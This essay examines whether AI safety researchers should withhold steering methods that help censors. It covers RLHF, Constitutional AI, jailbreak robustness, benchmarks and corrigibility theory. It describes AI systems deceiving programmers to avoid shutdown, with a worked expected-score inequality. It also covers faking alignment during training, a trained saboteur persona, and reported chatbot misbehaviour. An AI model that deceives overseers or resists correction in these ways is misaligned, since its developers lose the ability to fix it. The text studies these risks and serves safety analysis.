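# Selective publication of AI safety research: catastrophe prevention versus general methods for steering models

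## The proposal to publish some safety methods and withhold others

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system follow the goals or values that a chosen person or group intends. Researchers usually publish alignment methods openly, so anyone who trains a model can use them, including governments and companies that want a model to repeat their own version of events. One response is selective publication, in which researchers keep publishing the work that does most to prevent catastrophe but withhold techniques that mainly make a model obey its trainer. The trainer is the developer that sets a model's intended behaviour, or whoever gives that developer orders.

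Catastrophic risk covers mass harm and the lasting loss of human control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes two routes to it for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI better than people at virtually every intellectual task. In a takeover catastrophe, the system has goals that its designers did not intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. In a misuse catastrophe, the system does what its operators want, which is to dominate everyone else. Alignment is the usual way to prevent a takeover, but it does not protect against operators with bad aims, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

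In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) define alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended, so an aligned system can still behave badly. Better alignment usually reduces misuse by customers. If the developer forbids help with bioweapons, for example, a better-aligned chatbot refuses more reliably. But if the party in charge has bad aims, better alignment makes things worse. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system acts for. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much a system's behaviour depends on whose wishes it follows. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless, and when a tester played an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating named leaders of the field.

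Steerability is a more neutral property. It is how reliably the people who train or configure a model can make it behave in any way they choose, so a highly steerable model is as useful to a propaganda ministry as to a hospital.

### How developers shape a model

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They can intervene before this pretraining, after it, and while people use the finished product.

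Before pretraining, developers remove duplicates, personal information and low-quality or adult pages from the data, some by keyword and some with a trained classifier that scores each page. A model cannot produce facts that were not in its training text unless someone supplies them later, in further training or in the conversation.

After pretraining, developers train the text predictor to act as an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Two newer methods replace much of the human labour with written rules. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has the model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of principles, while OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains it to reason over a set of policies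 before it replies. This stage also includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline chosen kinds of request.

When a model is in use, developers add a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions placed before the user's words. Many also run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks those that a written policy prohibits.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, compare these interventions by what they demand of someone who wants to misuse them. Their position paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and they rate the stages like this:

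| | Filtering before pretraining | Training after pretraining | Control at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | The running system |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Skill needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
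| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Methods that change a model more deeply also cost more. Anyone who runs a chatbot can rewrite its system prompt in minutes, but the underlying model keeps all its knowledge and tendencies. Training after pretraining changes the weights, but users can often get around it with jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's restrictions), and anyone who holds the weights can train it away. Only filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning the knowledge at all, and few can afford to do that.

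These judgements are qualitative and not based on measured costs. They still suggest that new research would help a censor most by making the cheap controls more precise and harder to evade, which is the aim of much work against jailbreaks. Ball and Hackemann point out that each gain in a classifier's accuracy also makes censorship more effective.

### Censorship and manipulation with the same tools

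Every alignment method suppresses or alters some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for when this becomes misuse. They consider a use to be misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and the access to information proclaimed in the Universal Declaration of 1948. They also consider it misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

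They intend a strict definition that leaves aside contested questions such as where hate speech begins. The private-interest condition is looser. Read literally, it covers a company that quietly tunes its chatbot to favour its own products, which is objectionable but far less serious than a state hiding a massacre. The useful part of the definition is the clause about what users can see. It distinguishes open censorship, where users can see the refusal and know to look elsewhere, from covert censorship, which hides that anyone is withholding or falsifying information. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a university news item about the paper's award at ICML, Hackemann points out that even a plain refusal can mislead, because it may look like ignorance when the trainer has instructed the model not to answer.

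There are documented cases at all three stages. Chinese companies filter "problematic" text out of training data and compile keyword lists, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Ball and Hackemann. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training domestic models. China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare test questions and prompts that models must refuse. In May 2024, the regulator also revealed plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point philosophy. During use, the Chinese model Yi-large generated an answer critical of Xi and then replaced it with a refusal while Financial Times journalists watched.

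Private owners do the same. Elon Musk said he planned to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon shifted, apparently through changes to its system prompt. Grok later promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Some edits had unintended results, as when Grok praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust's death toll after being instructed to be more "politically incorrect".

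Western models also censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese. This happens without any deliberate act by the developer, because state censorship has shaped the Chinese text available for training.

These cases are convincing evidence that alignment tools work for censors, but much weaker evidence about the effects of publication. Keyword lists and system prompts are simple and old, and in none of the cases did a censor rely on a recent result from a research paper. Still, Grok's misfires suggest that a cruder operator lacks the finer control that better steering methods would supply.

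Ball and Hackemann expect the stakes to grow. In a Reuters survey of six countries, the share of respondents who use generative AI weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and looking for information was the main use. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, supply the leading models. A company that wants to sell in a strict market may find it cheaper to apply that market's rules to everybody. Freedom House, which monitors civil liberties, reports that internet freedom has fallen for 15 consecutive years.

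They propose verifiable alignment, many competing models, and awareness. Verifiable alignment would let outsiders establish what values a model follows and what it suppresses. Developers would release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Since a government may be the censor, researchers would also build benchmarks that detect suppression and political bias without the developer's cooperation. Competition matters because no single model will be neutral, and a user who discovers a slant needs another model to switch to. Awareness means media literacy for the public and, for researchers, serious discussion of misuse in their papers, including in the impact statements that conferences ask for.

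Ball and Hackemann do not ask anyone to withhold a method. If anything, they favor openness, since they call for developers to disclose how they align their models.

### Stopping the research or publishing all of it

Ball and Hackemann do not think the warning justifies ending alignment research. They point to reported suicides connected with faulty alignment, and argue that criminals and terrorists would find poorly aligned models easier to exploit and that the damage from a misaligned system grows as it acts with less supervision. They also describe the libertarian case for ending the research, which holds that adults should be free to obtain the information they ask for, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check what people write in Word. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as virtual private networks are for people behind a national firewall.

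Ball and Hackemann respond less thoroughly to critics who think the warning is overblown. One objection is that the law protects people in liberal democracies. They answer that it does so only if the rule of law is strong and states are willing and able to check models, including foreign ones. In the United States, the First Amendment might even protect a private company that slants its model. They also raise the objection that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, as China has, but they don't answer it.

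One answer to this objection is that a ban removes a rival source of information but leaves the government without a chatbot of its own. A government that wants the economic benefits of AI has to make some model both useful and politically safe, and it would use steering methods to do so. The objection still weighs against withholding, though, because a censor with several tools loses less when one of them goes unpublished.

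At the other extreme, researchers could publish every alignment method. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that states should release alignment code, training procedures and evaluations but keep capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) private. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If it classifies the method, its rivals keep using less safe systems, and the risk that somebody loses control of one does not fall. If it publishes the method, its rivals' systems become safer and the United States keeps its lead, because an alignment method does not help anyone train a bigger model. Openness would also earn public trust and attract researchers, who like to publish.

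Some methods, such as RLHF, improve safety and capability together. For these, the post proposes redacting the capability details where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss. An independent body like NIST, the American standards agency, would decide what counts as an alignment improvement.

The whole argument depends on the premise that alignment methods help only against loss of control. Ball and Hackemann's cases contradict that premise, and so does the post's own account of dictatorship. According to the post, rulers have always depended on enforcers with families and moral limits, and autonomous systems would free them from that dependence. But this would happen only if the systems reliably followed orders, which is what alignment to a ruler provides. This criticism only slightly weakens the case for publishing a method that detects deception, but it seems to weaken the case much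 more for a method that makes a model follow any written policy.

### Where selective publication comes from

The idea of holding back some research while speeding up other research is known as "differential technological development", a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's later wording, a strategy to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and to accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce threats to humanity's existence.

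Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle that governments, philanthropic funders and companies could apply. They emphasise relative timing, arguing that it may help to delay a technology that increases risk while advancing defences, safety measures and less risky substitutes, much as governments already favour low-emission technologies. On this view, withholding a method can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stay secret for ever. The benefit depends on the counterfactual delay, meaning how much later an actor would obtain the method if nobody published it.

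In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals to be plausibly good. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities looked more dangerous to him, because it could tighten a race in which a developer that slows down for safety loses. He also noted that exceptions to openness are hard to make because they require people to single out particular applications, and basic AI research mostly produces general techniques with many uses. Steering methods are general techniques of this kind.

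When OpenAI was new, it made openness part of its brand. But in its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter and Bostrom's paper both favor openness about safety research, but neither distinguishes one safety method from another.

### The proposal as a reconstruction

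Some published proposals are similar, but none appears to recommend exactly this policy of publishing safety methods that prevent catastrophe while withholding methods that mainly make models easier to steer.

Guest and colleagues have already made most of this proposal. They advise governments and foundations to favour alignment work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway. They also suggest sharing some "dual-use" findings only with people who build safeguards, perhaps through a national AI safety institute. This is a form of vetted sharing, which means giving research to approved recipients under agreed conditions instead of publishing it. They acknowledge that this goes against scientific norms of openness and makes a finding harder to check and build on, so it will often be the wrong choice.

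However, they use "dual-use" to mean findings that might speed up dangerous capabilities. For the bad principal problem, they suggest other remedies, such as keeping large computing clusters and the weights of powerful models away from malicious actors. They do not propose restricted sharing as a defence against this problem.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung come closest to drawing a line between catastrophe prevention and general methods for steering models. They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to reduce the risk of takeover without designing techniques for fine-grained control of a model's behaviour. Their proposal is about which techniques to develop, so it doesn't help a researcher who already has a fine-grained control technique decide whether to publish it.

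Some people advocate secrecy about alignment ideas. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post, recommends something like an infohazard policy, meaning rules on who may see ideas that are dangerous to spread. It cites risks including malicious use and the possibility that partly successful alignment makes outcomes with vast suffering more likely. The earlier *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* discusses whether publishing work that reverse-engineers the algorithms inside a model would speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also notes that publication is very hard to reverse, which applies to safety methods too, since a researcher who withholds one can still release it later.

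Under a proposal that combines these parts, researchers would publish a safety method if its main effect is to lower catastrophic risk. If its main effect is to make models easier to steer, they would withhold it or share it only with vetted developers who need it for safety. They would be betting that this delays censors more than it hampers people working to prevent catastrophe.

The proposal relies heavily on the term "main effect", because safety methods can also make a model easier or harder to misuse. Corrigibility, a model's disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those responsible for it, protects people from a system that resists them. It also removes one possible obstacle to a tyrant, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that a system which preserves its own goals may be harder to misuse in some ways. Honesty training teaches a model to assert only what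 it represents as true and not to mislead by omission, which seems poorly suited to covert censorship. An interpretability audit examines a model's internal workings and behaviour for goals or knowledge it does not disclose, which may include goals its trainer put there on purpose.

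## Sorting a method by what it lets its user do

Most safety methods have several effects, so a researcher needs a way to work out which one matters most. Three questions help:

1. Which catastrophe does the method make less likely, and by what steps?
2. What access to a model does someone need in order to use it?
3. Would the method work unchanged if someone replaced its target with a list of banned political views?

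The target is whatever the method pushes a model towards, such as a set of preferred answers or a written list of principles.

The steps matter because almost any safety paper can name a catastrophe. The claim that "better alignment makes AI safer" omits these steps. A usable answer would be that a system might pursue a hidden goal after release, that the method finds such goals during testing, and that the developer then holds the system back. The word "alignment" is too broad to replace such an answer. Papernotes' *Position* summarises a 2026 ICML paper that splits alignment into task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, and argues that progress on one often undermines another. A method that only makes a chatbot better at its job may prevent no catastrophe, and it can even do harm. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", where alignment work makes a system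 safe enough for its developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for society.

Who could misuse a method depends on how much access to the model it requires. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can send prompts to a model can try to jailbreak it, while RLHF requires at least a service that lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further). Other methods need the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Only the developer has these unless the weights are public or stolen. These requirements make misuse harder for a lone terrorist, but not for whoever trains the model, since they already have full access.

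There is a real example of the replaced-target question in China. According to reporting cited by Ball and Hackemann, about half of the 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the country's internet regulator wants models to refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Refusal training works the same way on the political prompts as on the rest. Publishing a method gives a censor much less if the method fails with the new target or needs a lot of extra research to work with it.

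### The alignment dilemma

This sorting would be pointless if all alignment work increased misuse equally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider why it might, starting from the dilemma that a misaligned AGI may take over, while an aligned one may let its operators dominate everyone else.

They defend the claim about takeover against two objections. The first, from a 2024 paper by Sharadin, is that extreme power rarely serves a goal better than moderate power, and that disempowering humanity has downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that more resources always help achieve an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure". The second objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits that different situations trigger, rather than a single-minded maximiser. They answer that any AGI would be able to plan, and that training could also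 reward power-seeking habits. They conclude only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

The definition of alignment does not by itself establish the claim about misuse. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, including terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung restate this in terms of a group A, the people whose goals the system follows. The system gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside A, so there is no limit to how badly it may treat them. But A could include every being whose interests matter morally, and then nobody would be outside it.

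This defense of alignment works better in principle than in practice. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge, many people can use the same techniques to overwrite a model's goals, so A may end up being whoever trained the model last.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough to prevent a takeover but too unreliable to carry out a tyrant's long plan. Partial alignment might instead allow one catastrophic act of misuse while barely reducing the risk of takeover.

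Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A system is statically aligned with A if its goals match A's goals now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as A's goals change. A chatbot trained once on a ministry's list of forbidden subjects for this year is statically aligned with the ministry. It would be dynamically aligned if it obeyed each new list the ministry sent. Dynamic alignment is more useful for misuse because plans with many steps need continuing control. However, static alignment can decay into misalignment, which brings back the risk of takeover. Corrigibility likewise makes a system more useful for misuse while reducing the risk of takeover.

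Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't decide whether current training produces the static or the dynamic kind. Teaching a model to follow arbitrary instructions looks dynamic, while fitting it to a fixed set of preferences looks static. A static method makes more work for a censor, who has to run it again whenever the party line changes.

They conclude that the tradeoff between preventing takeover and preventing misuse is an empirical question. The answer depends on the technique and on who uses it, so one has to look at particular methods.

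### Feedback, representations and robustness

"Learning from feedback" includes RLHF, Constitutional AI and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think these methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model a better source of hazardous information. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but not reliably, because jailbreaks and further fine-tuning easily defeat it. Designers can also use these methods to give a model whatever goals they like.

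Their underlying argument is that an AI system without any alignment would be too unpredictable to misuse systematically. This is persuasive about alignment methods taken together, but less so about publishing one more, since researchers published RLHF in 2017 and a would-be tyrant already has it.

In representation engineering, researchers train a classifier to detect what a model's activations represent, such as honesty, and then insert a chosen representation to change the model's behaviour. The same procedure can make a model more or less honest, so the target is very easy to replace. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that this method, too, plausibly makes misuse easier, though for now mainly by developers, because it requires access to the model's activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the geometry of a representation can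 predict whether steering will succeed. Its ethics section warns that malicious actors could use this to find easily steered representations and induce biased behaviour. The experiments used only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that the technique would produce fluent propaganda.

Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it is a good candidate for reducing the tradeoff, because it stabilises behaviour without determining what that behaviour should be. They see no comparably direct path from robustness research to a misuse catastrophe. In a footnote, they add that a perfectly robust system might be impossible to redirect, which could indirectly raise misalignment risk if someone had chosen its goals badly.

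That concession should go further, because people can choose bad goals on purpose. Suppose a government trains a chatbot to deny a massacre, and users jailbreak it to get the truth. Research on resisting jailbreaks would help the government block those jailbreaks without any modification to the method. Robustness therefore avoids the tradeoff when the danger comes from users, but not when it comes from the trainer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between users and designers, but they don't apply the distinction to robustness.

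Still, robustness research is less useful than a steering method to a trainer with bad aims, because the trainer must already have some way to instil the goal. The field is also varied, and a technique that helps an image classifier handle unusual photographs is of little use to someone who wants to censor a chatbot.

### What the developers of Constitutional AI admitted

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that their ideas "have a dual use", as do most methods that can control AI behaviour. They said the methods make it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, and so "also make it easier to train pernicious systems". They thought the supervised version, in which a model learns from its own revised answers, might be particularly accessible because it doesn't need an efficient system for reinforcement learning on large models.

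Elsewhere in the paper, they describe how easily the target can change. They call the methods "very general" and expect them to work for changing a model's tone or personality, or its answers to specific categories of question. When their own models became preachy and accusatory, they rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and the behaviour seemed to improve.

They also raised the concern that needing less human feedback could lead developers to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. Needing less feedback could help a censor, because RLHF can require tens of thousands of human judgements, and each person hired to make them could refuse or talk to a journalist. Training with a written constitution requires far fewer people.

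Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a policy memo from April 2023, repeats the warning about pernicious systems. It also lists transparency as a benefit, since written principles let users and regulators see what a model is supposed to do. But this works only if the developer publishes the principles, which a covert censor would not do.

Similar statements have become more general. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether adding more positive writing about AI to the training text makes models better behaved. Its impact statement says that any technique for shaping a model's values could serve bad actors, including methods used after pretraining. This is true but doesn't help sort methods, because it treats them all alike. The 2022 admission is more useful because it identifies what the method makes easier and which version is easiest to use.

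### Earlier tests separated safety from capability

Researchers had already tried to sort safety work by a different side effect, how much it adds to general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called these contributions "capabilities externalities". Training on users' preferences produces them because users prefer smarter models. So does work on truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) and honesty. Greater accuracy is greater capability, so they advised safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

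One recommendation is to measure a method twice, once on its safety goal and once on something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method improves the balance between safety and capability if safety rises by more than the added capability would explain. Anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the training data, is an example. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without much gain in accuracy.

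Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a similar idea to the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. For 26 chat models, they collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks in a matrix $B$, with one row per model, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighting of benchmarks along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Each model's capability score was

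$$\text{score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between these scores and each safety benchmark, which measures how closely the two rankings of models agree. They arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
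| ANLI | Handles older kinds of trick question | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attempts to defeat its restrictions | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

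For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40% as low. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability and computing power, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. It was hard to guess which benchmarks had this problem. For example, the trick questions and the jailbreak tests were both supposed to measure robustness, but only scores on the trick questions rose with capability.

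The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Even with newer data, passing a capability test wouldn't answer the replaced-target question, because a method can add nothing to capability and still make a model much easier to control. Jailbreak resistance, for example, does well on this test because capable models don't acquire it automatically, which makes it a good subject for dedicated safety research, but a censor also badly needs it.

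### Measuring obedience to any set of rules

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with the same method, one on an ordinary safety policy and the other on a censor's rules, and compare how well each copy followed its rules. No published study appears to have done this, but some recent work comes close.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used a variant of Constitutional AI to give models 11 personas. Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger "teacher" model answered prompts while following the constitution, and the researchers used DPO to train a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained the smaller model on 12,000 reflections and conversations it had written in its new character.

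One persona was loving, another put the flourishing of humanity first, and a third was a saboteur that hid malice in apparently helpful advice. The same procedure produced all the personas, with changes only to the constitution and the data generated from it. The procedure worked on three open-weight models with little or no loss of general ability, and the personas withstood hostile prompts better than ones created with system prompts or by steering activations.

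This is good evidence that the target of constitutional training can be replaced. However, the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the personas changed the manner of an answer more than its content. Nobody trained a model to deny a historical event, so it is unclear how well the procedure would suppress facts a model already knows.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measure how well finished models follow any rulebook someone supplies. They extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including financial regulations and the behaviour policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. They removed those that a chatbot could not obey or break in a single response, and some that were unsafe to test. They then wrote four prompts for each remaining rule, the last of which put the model under adversarial pressure. Another model judged the answers, with more weight on strict requirements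 than on recommendations.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed 70.7% of the strict requirements that applied to it in OpenAI's own policy. Two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of theirs. Evidently, a written policy doesn't guarantee a model that follows it, even when the policy is a censor's. The absolute scores are imprecise, since one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale depending on the judge, but the ranking of models stayed the same.

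To test a training method this way, researchers would have to measure a model before and after training. They would also need to change how they score refusals, because Rhodes and Singer exclude prompts that a model declines to answer, and a censor's rules often require the model to decline.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can enforce an unfamiliar policy on other people's conversations, which is the job of a safeguard classifier. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, wrote 3,000 policies containing 61,699 rules. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly which rules a conversation had broken in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. This fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies around invented concepts.

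Testing on invented policies is close to a replaced-target test, because a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety. But the low scores overstate how hard arbitrary enforcement would be for a censor. A model was scored correct only if it found every broken rule and no others, whereas a censor can block an answer after spotting one violation and may not mind blocking some harmless answers too.

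### The questions applied to three methods

The table sorts preference training, Constitutional AI and robustness by what each lets its user do. For robustness, it uses the example of training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks.

| | Preference training (RLHF) | Constitutional AI | Training against jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe made less likely | Takeover, if the learned preferences hold in new situations; misuse by users, if refusals hold | The same | Misuse by users, such as help with a bioweapon |
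| What could break the chain | Jailbreaks and further fine-tuning | The same, plus less human observation | A trainer with bad aims |
| What the user of the method needs | Ability to fine-tune the model, and many human judgements | Ability to fine-tune the model, and a list of principles | Ability to fine-tune the model, and examples of attacks |
| If the target is a list of banned views | Works, with new human judgements | Works, with new principles | Works, with new examples of attacks |
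| Main effect | Steering | Steering, at lower cost | Protection from users, but also stronger control by the trainer |

Constitutional AI is easier to redirect than RLHF. A censor can change the target of Constitutional AI by editing a page of text, but changing the target of RLHF requires selecting and briefing people who will apply the banned list consistently. Training against jailbreaks is the hardest to classify because it has the clearest route to preventing a catastrophe and also a direct use in censorship. How to treat it depends on how likely each outcome is and on what withholding it would change.

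All three methods are already public, so a researcher today is more likely to be deciding whether to publish an improvement to one of them. The questions should then apply only to the improvement. For example, a way to do constitutional training with a tenth of the data would make steering models easier, even if its only published test involved refusing to help with bioweapons.

### Why a paper's stated purpose is a poor guide

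*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* explains in its discussion that the method could serve almost any purpose. Someone sorting papers by purpose would still put it with the safety work because of its subtitle, and publish it without much thought. *SafePyramid* presents a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues give as examples a video platform protecting young people and a gaming forum dealing with posts about cheating, but a policy against discussing Tiananmen would fit into the same benchmark.

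Research can also be labeled safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Ren and colleagues describe this as "safety by association", and say that some of this research is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper. Companies that want good publicity and researchers who want grants have reasons to encourage this labeling.

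The opposite mistake is to withhold whatever sounds dangerous. In *Open Character Training*, keeping the saboteur's constitution secret would achieve little, because it is about ten sentences long and anyone could write another. The training procedure is the difficult part to reproduce, and the same procedure produced the loving persona.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want technical alignment papers to briefly assess whether the technique makes misuse by irresponsible or malicious actors more likely. Such an assessment would be most informative if it described the method without words like "safe" and "harmful". Described this way, Constitutional AI is a method that uses little human labour to train a model to follow a page of written principles.

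## Methods that make a model obey its trainer

Preference training and Constitutional AI are mainly steering methods, so a researcher who followed the proposal would hesitate to publish an improvement to either. That hesitation makes sense only if AI can be made safe without the improvement. Some researchers believe that obedience to people is the main protection against an AI takeover, while others fear obedient systems at least as much as disobedient ones.

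### Why obedience looks like protection

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defined alignment narrowly. He called a system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is now known as intent alignment, because it concerns the system's motives and not its knowledge. If A buys apples for H, mistakenly thinking H prefers them to oranges, A is badly informed but still aligned. The definition also doesn't require that what H wants is good.

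Even such a modest target is worth having if missing it could be irreversible, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why it could be. Suppose programmers want a system to maximise one quantity, U\*, but a mistake leaves it maximising another, U. Changing its goal to U\* would lead it to produce less U, so by its current goal it has a reason to prevent the change and to deceive anyone who might make it. It might even pursue U\* until it is too powerful to stop. Telling it what they meant doesn't help, because it can understand their intention and still judge every option by U.

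Soares and colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives. They required at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It repairs broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports them.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

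The system could meet all four requirements on this list and still decline to do other things it is ordered to do, such as writing propaganda.

Even an off switch turns out to be hard to specify. In the paper's simplest model, the system acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the system acts again. If they don't press it, the system scores the outcome by its ordinary goal. If they do and it shuts down, it gets a fixed score $c$. Say that honest behaviour scores $v$ when nobody presses the button, and that the programmers press it with probability $p$. Deceiving them costs $\chi$ points and lowers that probability by $\delta$. Deception then has the higher expected score whenever

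$$c < v - \chi - \frac{(1-p)\,\chi}{\delta}$$

With $v = 100$, $\chi = 5$, $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$, the threshold is 85, so the system gains by deceiving its programmers if shutdown is worth less than that. If shutdown is worth too much, the system gains from being switched off and might do something alarming to make that happen. Setting $c$ equal to the best score available without a shutdown removes both incentives in this small example. But a full solution must also make the system pass the shutdown behaviour on to whatever it builds, and pursue its ordinary goal the rest of the time. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that did all of this.

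Another approach leaves the system unsure what people value, so that it treats an order to shut down as evidence that it is doing something wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this reason to obey can disappear if the programmers specify the rewards incorrectly. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposed systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argued that this would avoid some dangerous incentives.

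Most of this theory concerns agents that maximise an explicit score, and a chatbot has no such score written into it. The theory explains why a system might defend a wrong goal, but it can't predict how often training will produce a system that does.

### How developers repair a mistake

The practical case for corrigibility is that developers will get a model's values wrong and need to fix them later. Imagine a developer that wants a medical chatbot to be candid. The people who rated its training answers preferred comforting ones, so it learned to comfort. The repair then goes like this:

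1. A doctor notices that the chatbot has played down a dangerous symptom. When the developers ask why, it gives its actual reasons.
2. They take it out of service, and it doesn't copy itself elsewhere or talk them out of it.
3. They retrain it on better ratings. It doesn't fake candour during training in order to keep its old goal.
4. They test it again, find a smaller error and repeat the process, which works because the retrained model still accepts correction.

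If a model resists at any of these steps, the mistake could remain. The third step is the most worrying, because a model that fakes its answers in training would also pass the tests afterwards. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security. Work on corrigibility seems especially likely to do this, because a model that accepts every correction in the laboratory may not yet be capable enough to resist one.

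If the developer were a propaganda ministry and its chatbot described a massacre accurately, the ministry would consider the description an error, and the same four steps would remove it. Corrigibility preserves the trainer's ability to correct the model, whatever the trainer thinks needs correcting.

### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to make corrigibility a model's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes models whose overriding objective is to empower a designated principal to guide, correct and control them. Harms argues that any second goal, even an ethical one, gives a model something to defend against correction. He also thinks developers might be able to recover from a near miss, because a mostly corrigible model would help them remove its remaining faults, whereas a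 model with slightly wrong ethics would be more likely to try to keep them.

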